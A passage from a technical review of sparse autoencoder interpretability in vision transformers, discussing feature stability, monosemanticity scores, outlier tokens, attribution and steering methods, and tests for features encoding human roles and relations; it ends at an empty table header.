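Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i* in the first dictionary, $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is the direction of its partner in the second, and all directions have length 1. Identical dictionaries score 1. A TopK SAE on DINOv2 scored around 0.5. Fel and colleagues interpret this to mean that, as a first approximation, half of the features reappear in a rerun and new ones replace the rest. The average alone doesn't establish that, since it would also be 0.5 if every feature had a similarity of 0.5 to its partner. Under either interpretation, the accident feature in CLIP might not reappear in a second run, and its absence from a single DINOv2 dictionary is weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks such a feature.

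Fel and colleagues made the dictionaries much more stable by requiring every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that this stability is an artefact of starting both runs from the same cluster centres. In its tests on a small language model, dictionaries with this constraint and random starting points converged at about half the rate of ordinary TopK ones.

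In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) still treat it as an open question whether SAE features reflect the model or only the training procedure. They built artificial activations from known features and checked whether SAEs could recover them. The average cosine similarity between a TopK SAE's directions and the correct ones fell from 0.98 with 3,072 true features to 0.18 with 12,288. Recovery also got worse when some features were much rarer than others, which matters here because a role such as "nurse" will be rare in most image collections. Their alternative drops the encoder and searches for the best combination of features for each activation separately. In tests on vision and language models, it raised the consistency between dictionaries by 17.6 percent over the average of six kinds of SAE.

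For the accident feature, a probe would be a more direct check. If a probe trained to detect accidents from DINOv2's activations on photographs also worked on cartoons, DINOv2 would represent accidents in a way that carries across styles, regardless of which features the autoencoder had learned. If repeated attempts failed, the case for captions would be much stronger.

### Emotion features from SigLIP

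*Interpretable Emotional Intelligence*, an individual's project, looked for emotion features in SigLIP using an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on images from Reddit. It used EMOTIC, a dataset of 23,000 images of people labelled with 26 emotions. To find the features for one emotion, it used that emotion's images as a query and images for other emotions as a negative query, to subtract the features common to all of them.

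Some of the features this search found have top images without people, even though every image in the query showed people. As with the emotion neurons Goh and colleagues found, a feature that ranks high for "excitement" may represent an exciting kind of scene rather than anyone's state of mind.

The results for "esteem" are more relevant to roles. The top feature shows men in positions of power, such as chief executives and politicians. The second shows guitars, home-built computers and Warhammer, a tabletop war game, and the third shows groups of men from television series. For "disapproval", the top three features all show women. The creator calls this gender bias and suggests that it could come from SigLIP, EMOTIC, Reddit or all three.

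The first esteem feature could represent the role of "leader", or it could respond to men in suits. Nothing in the project distinguishes the two. A useful test would include women who run companies and men in suits who are wedding guests.

Appearance can explain some features that seem to concern people. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to study a classifier that labels celebrity portraits as male or female from CLIP's output. Raising a "bearded" feature pushed the classifier towards male, raising a "blonde" feature pushed it towards female, and raising a glasses feature pushed it modestly towards male. These are causal effects on how people are classified, but the features themselves represent hair and glasses.

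### How ImageNet limits the catalogue

Fry, Stevens and colleagues, and Olson and colleagues all trained their SAEs on ImageNet-1k rather than Reddit images. ImageNet-1k is poorly suited to finding features for human roles, because only three of its 1,000 classes name a kind of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Another 118 are breeds of dog, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) sorted all the classes into 11 broad groups, with one for dogs and one for clothes but none for people.

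Of the three, only "groom" depends on a relation to another person, and photographs of grooms mostly show a man in a formal suit. The other two can be recognized by their equipment.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) notes that people also appear incidentally in other classes, in photographs of pets, household objects and sports. In these photographs, they appear with the object the class is about. The groups of similar classes listed in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) include ten for robes and other overgarments, three for suits, three for helmets and three for baby beds. A parent in ImageNet-1k is therefore quite likely to be next to a crib, so a feature for cribs would look like a feature for parents.

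The full ImageNet has 2,832 categories of people, but *Towards Fairer Datasets* judged only 139 of them to be both inoffensive and easy to recognize in an image. From these, *Addressing Weak Decision Boundaries in Image Classification* (2023) built a set of 40 occupations, including lifeguard, carpenter and flight attendant. An SAE trained on such images, or at least inspected with them, would be more likely to reveal features for occupations, though these features might still respond to uniforms rather than the occupations themselves.

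The choice of images affects both which features an SAE learns and how researchers name them. If only three training images in a million show a nurse, a nurse feature hardly reduces the reconstruction error, so the SAE will probably learn a different feature instead, even if CLIP represents nurses well. After training, a researcher names each feature based on the images available in the collection. Fry's feature for Italy returned a surprising number of ambulances and the one for Harry Potter returned many bridges, and Fry attributed both results to ImageNet-1k.

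An odd result in Fry's study may show the first effect. CLIP became slightly better at matching ImageNet images to their class names when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. Fry tentatively suggests that the SAE discards content that is useful on the wider internet but lowers accuracy on ImageNet. If so, the discarded 14 percent of the variance is a natural place to look for information about jobs and families.

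The vision model's training images also affect how interpretable SAE features are. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) mentions that SAE features were hard to interpret in CLIP models trained mainly on captioned ImageNet pictures, so the experiments used models trained on CC12M, a larger set of images and captions from the web.

### Scores for how focused a feature is

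With tens of thousands of features in a dictionary, nobody can inspect them all, so researchers have tried to score them automatically. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. A separate image network, DINOv2 in their main experiments, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images *n* and *m*. The feature's activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are $a_n$ and $a_m$. The MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by the product of the activations:

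$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The reported scores can't have come from the formula printed in Pach and colleagues' paper, which divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. They give a koala feature a score of 0.9, but it is inactive on nearly every image, so dividing by the number of pairs would put its score close to zero. Their other example with a score of 0.9 is a hockey feature.

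To check the score against human judgement, they showed people the top 16 images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused. People agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. Agreement was 55.7 percent when the two neurons' scores were within 0.1 of each other and 93.5 percent when they differed by 0.8 or more.

SAEs help a great deal by this measure. The best original neuron in each CLIP layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary had no more features than the layer had dimensions. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00. This top score is less impressive than it sounds, because a feature that fires on only two near-identical photographs would also score about 1.

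A high score would not reveal a relation. Suppose a feature really does track "mother with her young". It responds at 1 to a koala carrying a joey, at 1 to a woman holding a baby and at 0.5 to a duck with ducklings. These images look very different, so let the similarity be 0.2 for the koala and the woman and 0.1 for the other two pairs. The score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 0.15$$

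A feature that fires only on close-ups of koalas could score 0.9. A relation feature will score lower the more kinds of mother it covers, and a researcher who inspects only the top-ranked features will miss it. The accident feature would also score low, since DINOv2 seems to lack the concept that links the accident photographs to the cartoons. A feature for scrubs, by contrast, would score well and look like a clean "nurse" feature.

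Later work casts doubt on the scores more generally. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the MonoSemanticity score with one based on explanations. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and use a model to caption every cell. From the captions and activations for five top images, a language model generates an explanation of what the feature responds to. It then uses this explanation to predict the activations on ten other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, the two scores did not correlate.

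Chiaburu and colleagues also report MonoSemanticity scores of at most 0.106 for their patch-level SAEs, much lower than Pach and colleagues found for whole images. Some of this gap may come from the printed formula, which divides by the number of pairs and so penalizes features that rarely fire. The sparsest type of SAE did have the lowest score for every model and dataset.

The explanation score isn't suited to relations either. The captioning model sees one cell at a time and is told to describe textures, shapes and colours. If the mother is in one cell and the baby in another, the model can't describe her holding it. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) avoids both captions and a second image network by counting how many active SAE features two images share. A common "baby" feature could raise the score for the koala and the woman, but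 it would raise it just as much for a nurse holding a baby.

Testing whether a feature encodes a relation requires images labeled for that relation. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of vision-language models on construction sites, ranks SAE features by how well each separates images by whether they contain a worker, whether they contain an excavator, and the relation between the two. If a feature separated images by the relation when all of them contained both a worker and an excavator, it would be tracking more than co-occurrence.

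## How the rest of the scene reaches a feature

Because of attention, a feature that fires on the adult's sleeve may depend on the child, the examination table or the whole scene. So where a feature fires can be a poor guide to what it detects.

### One attention step in numbers

In each attention head, learned matrices turn every token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key sets how much of token *j*'s value the head copies to token *i*:

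$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the queries and keys, which is 64 in the Base size. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1, so the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values.

This example uses three patches from the clinic photograph, one each on the adult, the child and the wall. To keep the numbers small, we give each token's vector three entries, for adult, child and wall content, and leave out the division by √*d*. The adult's patch starts as (3, 0, 0), and its query is (2, 1).

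| Patch | Key | Query · key | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Child | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 2, 0) |
| Wall | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 0, 1) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.245, 1.330, 0.090). The network adds this to the adult patch's vector in the residual stream, giving (3.245, 1.330, 0.090). The vector now contains information about a child, although none of the patch's pixels show one.

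Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). At the adult's patch, its activation is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 before the attention step and 0.6 × 3.245 + 0.8 × 1.330 = 3.01 after it. If we repeat the calculation with the child replaced by more wall, the activation after the step is 2.15. The adult's pixels are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the child.

This feature fires on adults and fires more strongly when a child is there, so it is easy to mistake for a parent detector. It would still reach 3.01 if the adult were a nurse. It would also reach 3.01 if the child sat on the other side of the waiting room, because the calculation doesn't use the child's location. A head can only treat a child in the adult's arms differently from a distant one if the queries and keys carry information about position.

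While this head copies from the child, another could copy from the examination table, and the layer adds their outputs. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this with the hypothesis that a token is a sum of several mixtures, which might place it near "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. If this is right, some content corresponds to a region of the activation space rather than a single direction, and the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns would describe it only approximately.

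### From corners to scenes

Information from other patches accumulates over many layers, so early features should depend on single patches and later ones on more of the image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) supports this. The researchers labelled about 6,600 SAE features by hand, 200 per layer, from CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on class labels. One feature in the first layer of the label-trained model detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner falls inside a single patch. A feature five layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

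The features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the gap between two objects or to vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet. A gap feature at least encodes spatial arrangement, which is needed to represent a relation such as "near" or "holding". Other features track only position. In the early layers, they fire on particular rows, columns or patches. The researchers traced how some of them feed into a later feature that fires on the left side of an object.

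The same tracing method showed how the model uses context to recognize objects. In the label-trained model, the late feature for "freight car" draws on features for containers and wheels, and also for graffiti, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. For tennis rackets, the researchers identified a feature for the court or the player. They removed one context feature for each of seven classes, then measured how well the model could tell images of the object from images that showed only its usual context. The AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and overall accuracy barely changed. This is causal evidence that context influences which objects the model recognizes. But the tracing method averages each feature over all patches, so it can't show which patch the information came from. To trace how a child affects the representation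 of a particular adult, researchers would need to keep the patches separate.

*VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports a similar progression in a larger, 24-layer CLIP transformer. SAEs trained on six of the layers learned features for position and colour in the early layers, objects in the middle and scene-level events in the late layers. The evidence for the event features consists of example images. The paper's case studies use a layer about three-quarters of the way through, where the features matched objects well. A later layer might work better for finding roles.

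Features can also move between layers during training. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained a small transformer on ImageNet-1k and compared the class token's SAE features across layers and training epochs. Features that moved usually moved towards earlier layers, and most of this movement happened early in training. Features also became more specific. In the first epoch, 70 of the 825 active features examined responded mainly to one ImageNet class, compared with 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300. The researchers avoided patch tokens because information about the whole image can leak into them, which makes it risky to read a patch feature as purely local.

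### Heat maps and features that fire elsewhere

Most work on patch features still displays them as heat maps. Lim, Choi and colleagues trained an SAE on all the tokens at layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP transformer in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (2025). To show where a feature is active, they multiply each image patch by the feature's activation there, which makes the active patches stand out. A feature for hens highlights the hen in two photographs with very different backgrounds, and one for dogs' noses is active on the nose.

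These maps look convincing for objects, but they can mislead readers into assuming that a feature always describes the patch where it fires. In the attention example, the map would show the activation of 3.01 on the adult, but not that 0.86 of it depends on the child.

Fel and colleagues found a more extreme case in DINOv2. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features and identified the ones that mattered most for recognizing each ImageNet class. For rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three included a feature that fires across the image except on the animal. It stops firing when the animal is masked out, so it isn't simply detecting background. Fel and colleagues call these features "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as meaning that the object is in the image but not at this patch.

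Such a feature depends on the rabbit, but its heat map would suggest that DINOv2 recognizes rabbits by the grass around them. The published examples are of animals, but the mechanism doesn't seem specific to them. In the clinic photograph, a feature could depend on the child but fire on the wall and the examination table, so a researcher might name it "clinic".

### Outlier tokens

Some background patches mislead for another reason. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few patch tokens in large vision transformers have a norm (vector length) about ten times that of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, these outliers make up 2.37 percent of tokens. They appear around layer 15 of 40, mostly on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain background.

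Outlier tokens contain less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens do, but much more about the rest of the image. A linear classifier could identify an ordinary token's position in the grid 41.7 percent of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8 percent. Darcet and colleagues also classified whole images using one randomly chosen patch token from each. On aircraft models, accuracy was 79.1 percent with an outlier and 17.1 percent with an ordinary token. On SUN, a dataset of scenes, it was 78.5 percent with an outlier and 37.7 percent with an ordinary token. The class token, which is meant to summarize the image, scored 78.6 percent on SUN, so a classifier can identify the type of scene about as well from an outlier token on a patch of blank wall.

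Darcet and colleagues think the network learns which patches are redundant and reuses their tokens to store global information. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, which correspond to no patch, so that the network could store this information there instead. When they trained models with registers, the outliers disappeared.

The location of an outlier is easy to change. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) studied OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and found that fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer's MLP seemed to create the outliers. They could place outliers anywhere in the image, even in the shape of a heart, by moving these neurons' activations to other patches. Moving the outliers into an added blank token left ImageNet accuracy essentially unchanged (77.5 percent, compared with 77.4 before). Switching the neurons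 off without providing a replacement reduced accuracy by about 20 percent, so the model needs this storage somewhere, though not at any particular place in the image.

Studies differ on which models have outliers. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found them in smaller models, including OpenCLIP Base, but not in DINOv2 Base. Ro and colleagues report outliers in DINOv2 Base, though they looked one layer earlier. Baxevanakis and colleagues also point out that a patch can receive a lot of attention from the class token without having an unusually high norm, so a bright spot on an attention map isn't always an outlier.

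Registers make the patch maps cleaner, but a researcher who inspects only patch tokens would miss any feature that fires only on registers. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of these in a DINOv2 model with registers. They respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style. A feature for a kind of social event could also fire only on registers, and the researcher would miss it too.

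In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) dispute that outliers hold this kind of content. They trained separate SAEs on registers and outliers in the small DINOv2 model. The register features seemed to concern high-level content, and the outlier features texture and background. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the outlier features.

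There are good reasons to doubt this interpretation of outliers. Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers in a DINOv2 model this small. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37 percent of tokens with the highest norms, a share that comes from the largest model, so these tokens may not be outliers. They also named the features by having a language model describe the image patches where each feature fired most. If outliers sit on plain background, those descriptions will mention background and texture regardless of what information the tokens contain. However, they also checked the names by comparing the activations with text in CLIP's space, and the results agreed. The removal results are weak evidence about individual features, since removing the five least active register features had almost the same effect (47 percent).

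### The Contextual Dependency Score

Ro and colleagues developed their Contextual Dependency Score to separate features that stay on the same content from features that move around with outliers. The score uses two crops of the same image that differ by one patch:

1. For each SAE feature, find the five images in the ImageNet-1k validation set that activate it most.
2. Resize each image so that it is one patch wider and taller than the model's input. Cut one crop from the top left and one from the bottom right. For a 14 × 14 grid, the crops share 13 × 13 = 169 patches with identical pixels. Only the patches' positions in the grid and a thin strip at the edges differ.
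3. Run both crops through CLIP and record the feature's activation at each of the shared patches.
4. Rescale each of the two activation maps so that it adds up to 1. Compute the earth mover's distance between them, which is the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other, with each unit of activation counted by how far it travels.
5. Divide by the length of the grid's diagonal and average over the five images.

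For the 14 × 14 grid, the score of feature *j* is

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5 \cdot 13\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{5} \mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

where the two *M*s are the rescaled maps for image *m*. If a feature fires on a single patch, and that patch is three columns and four rows away in the second crop, the distance is 5. A feature that did this in all five images would score 5 / 18.4 = 0.27. If only half of the activation moved, and only to the next patch, the distance would be 0.5 and the score 0.03.

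Ro and colleagues applied this to three CLIP models: B/16, L/14 and a version of L/14 that takes larger images. They trained each SAE on four random patch tokens per ImageNet-1k image. Most features had low scores, with separate peaks at higher scores, so they set the cutoff between the two groups at 0.14 for B/16, 0.20 for L/14 and 0.13 for the larger-image version. In B/16, a score above the cutoff means that a feature's activation moves by more than about 2.6 patches on average. High-scoring features made up 29 percent of the dictionary in B/16, 15 percent in L/14 and 32 percent in the larger-image version.

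They used the same crops to test whether outliers stay in place, comparing the maps of attention from the class token to the patches separately for outliers and other tokens. In B/16, the average distance across all heads was 5.39 patches for outliers and 2.50 for the rest. The gap was wider in the two L/14 models, and it also appeared in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and a transformer trained on class labels. Some of the gap probably comes from the measure, because attention on a handful of outliers can jump across the image more easily than attention spread over 160 other patches. Even so, a shift of one patch is often enough to change which piece of background becomes an outlier.

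High-scoring features fire mainly on outlier tokens. In B/16, the high-scoring group's average activation was 83.5 on outliers and 1.7 on other patches, while the low-scoring group averaged 10.4 on outliers and 31.5 on other patches. Ro and colleagues conclude that high-scoring features carry global information and low-scoring ones carry local information.

To see what each group contributes, they subtracted its part of the SAE reconstruction from CLIP's patch tokens and trained new linear classifiers on what remained. The tasks were to name the object in ImageNet photographs, label every pixel in a scene (segmentation) and estimate depth in indoor photographs.

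| Model | Features removed | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | None | 74.8 | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| B/16 | High-scoring | 75.5 | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| B/16 | Low-scoring | 64.9 | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| L/14 | None | 80.8 | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| L/14 | High-scoring | 81.3 | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| L/14 | Low-scoring | 78.3 | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| L/14, larger images | None | 80.7 | 24.9 | 0.806 |
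| L/14, larger images | High-scoring | 82.1 | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| L/14, larger images | Low-scoring | 82.9 | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Removing low-scoring features roughly halves the segmentation score and worsens the depth estimates in every model, which fits the idea that these features describe what is at each patch. But the comparison with removing high-scoring features is uneven, because the low-scoring group contains more than twice as many features and accounts for most of the activation on ordinary patches. Removing the high-scoring group barely changes those patches, so it could hardly have damaged segmentation. The depth classifier also received the intact class token, which could make up for any lost global information.

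Removing the high-scoring features slightly improved classification accuracy in all three models, so a linear classifier can identify an object without them. But in the larger-image model, removing the low-scoring features also improved accuracy. The remaining features, many of which fire on shifting bits of background, were enough to identify the object in 83 percent of images.

### Why the score says little about roles

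A feature for parents that fires on an adult only when a child is in the picture could easily end up in the low-scoring group. A shift of one patch moves the adult and the child together, and both crops contain all of both people unless the child is at the very edge. The feature therefore stays on the adult and scores close to zero, even though it depends on the child. Fel and colleagues' rabbit feature would probably score low as well, because it would cover the same background in both crops.

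The score would miss the dependence even if the crop did cut out the child, because it registers where a feature fires but not how strongly. In the attention example, removing the child reduced the activation at the adult's patch from 3.01 to 2.15. If that is the only patch where the feature fires, rescaling turns both maps into a single 1 in the same place, so the distance between them is 0.

A high score shows that the activation moves, often because the outliers have moved. It isn't evidence of a role or relation either, because the feature could represent the lighting, the type of room or the presence of a child somewhere in the image. A high score is useful as a warning that the location shown in the feature's heat map is unreliable.

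A more direct test would mask or replace the child, leave the adult's pixels unchanged, and compare the feature's raw activation at the adult's patch before and after. A large drop would show that the feature depends on the child, though not necessarily on how the child and adult are related.

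## Tests of what makes a feature fire

Researchers usually name a feature after what they see in its most active patches, but something else in the image may be making it fire. For example, a feature may fire on patches of a clinic wall because there is a child elsewhere in the image. To find the cause, researchers have to trace the activation back to the image, or change something in the image or the model and measure the result.

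### Tracing an activation back to the image

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, by Sangyu Han, Yearim Kim and Nojun Kwak, proposes Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), which scores every input patch by how much it contributed to one SAE feature's activation in one image. The best-performing version starts at the feature and works backwards through the SAE encoder and the transformer's layers. At each attention step, it divides the score among the tokens that the heads copied from. The patches with the highest scores can therefore be far from where the feature fires. In the earlier attention example, 0.86 of the activation on the adult's patch depended on the child, so CaFE should assign part of the score to the child.

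The researchers checked these scores with an insertion test. They started with a blank image, added patches of the original from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded how quickly the activation recovered. A deletion test removes the top patches from the full image and measures how quickly the activation falls. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on the full image. If the first two patches in one ranking restore it to 8, and the first two in another restore it only to 1, the first ranking better identifies which patches the activation depends on.

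The experiments used CLIP ViT-L/14, with a separate SAE for each layer, trained on 500 million ImageNet-1k patches. Inserting patches in the order CaFE ranked them restored a feature's activation faster than inserting them in order of the feature's own activation on each patch. CaFE's ranking helped slightly even for features that fire on the thing they represent. The paper describes only insertion tests, so there is less evidence about deletion.

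Most features fire near their evidence. The researchers inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found few exceptions before layer 9, all on the class token. The share of exceptions peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22. These exceptions tended to be abstract, like a feature for the number three, so features for social content may be among the easiest to mislabel.

One feature seemed to respond to open mouths, but CaFE showed that it also relied on the eyes and nose, which made "roaring face" a better label. Another, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor. According to the paper, it fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Attribution can't establish that the feature needs both, because it divides up the activation in images that already contain both. To test this, the researchers would also need images of the pills with a cheerful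 face and of the frown without the pills.

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, extended the method and renamed it Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation. They identified the pills alone as the evidence for "Despair". They also made more modest claims for the method, stating that they do not claim formal causal identification.

Roles pose a further problem because CaFE could produce the same map for a feature for "adult and child in the same image" and one for "adult holding child". Both features depend on the adult's patches and the child's.

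### Different properties in the same patches

Even the right patches can leave the property unclear. A patch of scrubs has a colour and a texture, and it also indicates an occupation. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by changing a feature inside the model and turning the result back into a picture. For a patch with activation vector $h$, they compute

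$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation, $w_k$ is its direction and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 0$ the feature disappears, and with $\gamma = 2$ it doubles. A separate decoder then generates an image from the altered vectors.

One feature's top images showed birds with pale tails, often in flight, so it could have represented the tail's colour, its pose or flight. Increasing the feature's activation turned the tail white, which suggests that the feature represents colour.

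To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues had a language model predict which of two new images would activate a feature more. For features of the vision transformer DINOv3 on a bird dataset, the language model was right 66.3 percent of the time after seeing the images that activate the feature most. Adding images that barely activate the feature raised this to 73.0 percent, and then adding the generated pictures raised it to 74.8 percent. The generated pictures helped in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, but the images that barely activate the feature helped much more.

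Control over features is also imperfect. Steering changed the target feature in the intended direction 64.4 percent of the time for patch features and 87.0 percent for class-token features. The datasets cover birds, cars and ImageNet objects, but the method could still help test a supposed "nurse" feature. If raising that feature only turned clothes blue-green, "scrubs" would be a better name for it.

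### Steering features to change CLIP's output

A correct label doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tested this systematically in CLIP ViT-B/32 by steering features. They compared each image with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, converted the similarities into probabilities, and repeated this after setting one feature to a high value on every patch. With the sum over words written out, their steerability score is

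$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{v} \big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word *v* for image *i* before steering and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ is the probability afterwards. If steering moves nearly all the probability to a word that was previously unlikely, the score is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten such words, the score is about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

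Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.10. In the deeper layers, 10 to 15 percent of features passed, as did a similar share of ordinary neurons. In one SAE at layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested were steerable, and about 100 put all the probability on a single word, as a "dragon" feature did. The SAE's main advantage was its size of 49,152 features. In a sample of a quarter of the features and neurons, the features could steer CLIP towards about 550 of the words and the neurons towards about 50.

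This score could easily miss a role. If a parenthood feature spread the probability evenly over 12 words such as "mother", "father", "toddler" and "bedtime", it would score 0.083 and fail, even though every word fits. A feature that promoted only "carrot" and "organization" would pass with 0.5. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure whether the words are related.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured interpretability and steerability separately for 65,536 features of a larger CLIP model. They labeled each feature based on the images that activate it. Then they set the feature to a fixed value on a blank white image and asked a vision-language model to name the contents in one word. They counted a feature as steerable if the answer was close to its label. Of the features, 18.8 percent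 were both interpretable and steerable, and 19.9 percent were interpretable but hard to steer. The exact shares mean little because the cutoffs were the average scores, but features with clear labels evidently did not always produce the matching answer.

### Blond hair and gender in CelebA

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether suppressing features could stop CLIP from relying on hair colour to classify gender. They used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits labelled as male or female and as blond or not blond. Blond hair is more common among the women, so relying on it can lead CLIP to misclassify blond men. The researchers set to zero every SAE feature that was more active on blond people than on others by a certain margin, which they tuned on separate images.

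Accuracy on the group that CLIP classified worst rose from 77.8 to 81.1 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 92.8 to 93.6 percent. Suppressing randomly chosen features left the worst group's accuracy unchanged. When the researchers chose a margin that favoured the worst group and allowed accuracy on the others to fall by up to 4 percent, the worst group's accuracy reached 86.7 percent.

These gains are small in absolute terms. The reported percentages are all consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs. If the group is that size, the first gain is six more correct answers (146 instead of 140) and the second is 16. Joseph and colleagues also reported the best of several SAEs for each layer. Still, accuracy on this group rose in every layer and hardly changed with the random controls, so the gains are probably not due to luck.

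The result is causal evidence that the suppressed features affect how CLIP classifies people, but weaker evidence that only hair colour matters. If most blond people in the training images are women, a feature for make-up could also be more active on the blond group, and the selection rule would include it. The top images did show blond hair, so this is less of a concern for the features Joseph and colleagues display. For a role such as "nurse", the same rule would probably also select features for scrubs, clinics and women.

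### Tracing CLIP's output back to its features

Steering each of 30,000 features in turn is slow. In *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instead estimate every feature's contribution to one match between an image and a text. If *y* is the similarity between the two, the contribution of feature *j* is approximately

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

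where $a_j$ is the feature's activation and the second factor is how quickly *y* changes as the activation changes. If the activation is 5 and each extra unit raises the similarity by 0.004, the feature contributes about 0.02.

Dreyer and colleagues checked these estimates on 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. They zeroed features one at a time, starting with those with the highest estimated contributions, and measured how much the similarity fell. In a second test, they started with every feature at zero and restored them in the same order. The estimates identified influential features much better than activation alone did. In the two largest models, some of the most active features contributed nothing to the similarity or reduced it. A "parent" feature could therefore fire strongly on a photograph without helping CLIP match the photograph to a caption about a parent.

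They then looked for features that contributed an unusual amount to the wrong class. For each ImageNet class, they measured how much every feature typically contributes on correct images, and flagged features that contributed far more than this on images of something else. They inspected the flagged features by hand and counted over 220 failures. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from compound nouns, writing in the image or misleading visual cues. Occupations could have the same problem, since the text "nurse" could also match a nurse shark.

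The method also worked on medical images. Dreyer and colleagues trained a classifier to detect melanoma from the output of a CLIP model for skin lesions. Two of the most influential features responded to a red or pink background. When the researchers added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. Attribution and image editing together provide stronger evidence than either would alone, because the attribution predicted which change to the image would matter. A researcher could test a nurse feature the same way by changing the colour of the scrubs.

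### A four-image test for a relation

None of these tests shows whether a feature responds to an adult holding a child or just to both being in the picture. Testing this requires images that differ only in how the same people are arranged.

In an invented example, a feature's top images suggest the label "parent with child". A researcher photographs the same adult and child in the same room from a fixed camera position, and records the feature's highest activation on any token, because the information may be on an outlier token in the background. The activations are 0.5 for the adult alone, 1.5 for the child alone, 2.4 for the two at opposite ends of the room and 5.4 for the adult holding the child.

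Adding the child to the picture of the adult raises the activation by 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9. Adding the adult to the picture of the child raises it by 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. The interaction adds 5.4 − 2.4 = 3.0, more than half of the final activation. The table compares this case with three clearer ones, which are also invented.

| Feature | Adult alone | Child alone | Both apart | Adult holding child | Effect of adding child | Effect of adding adult | Further effect of interaction |
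|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
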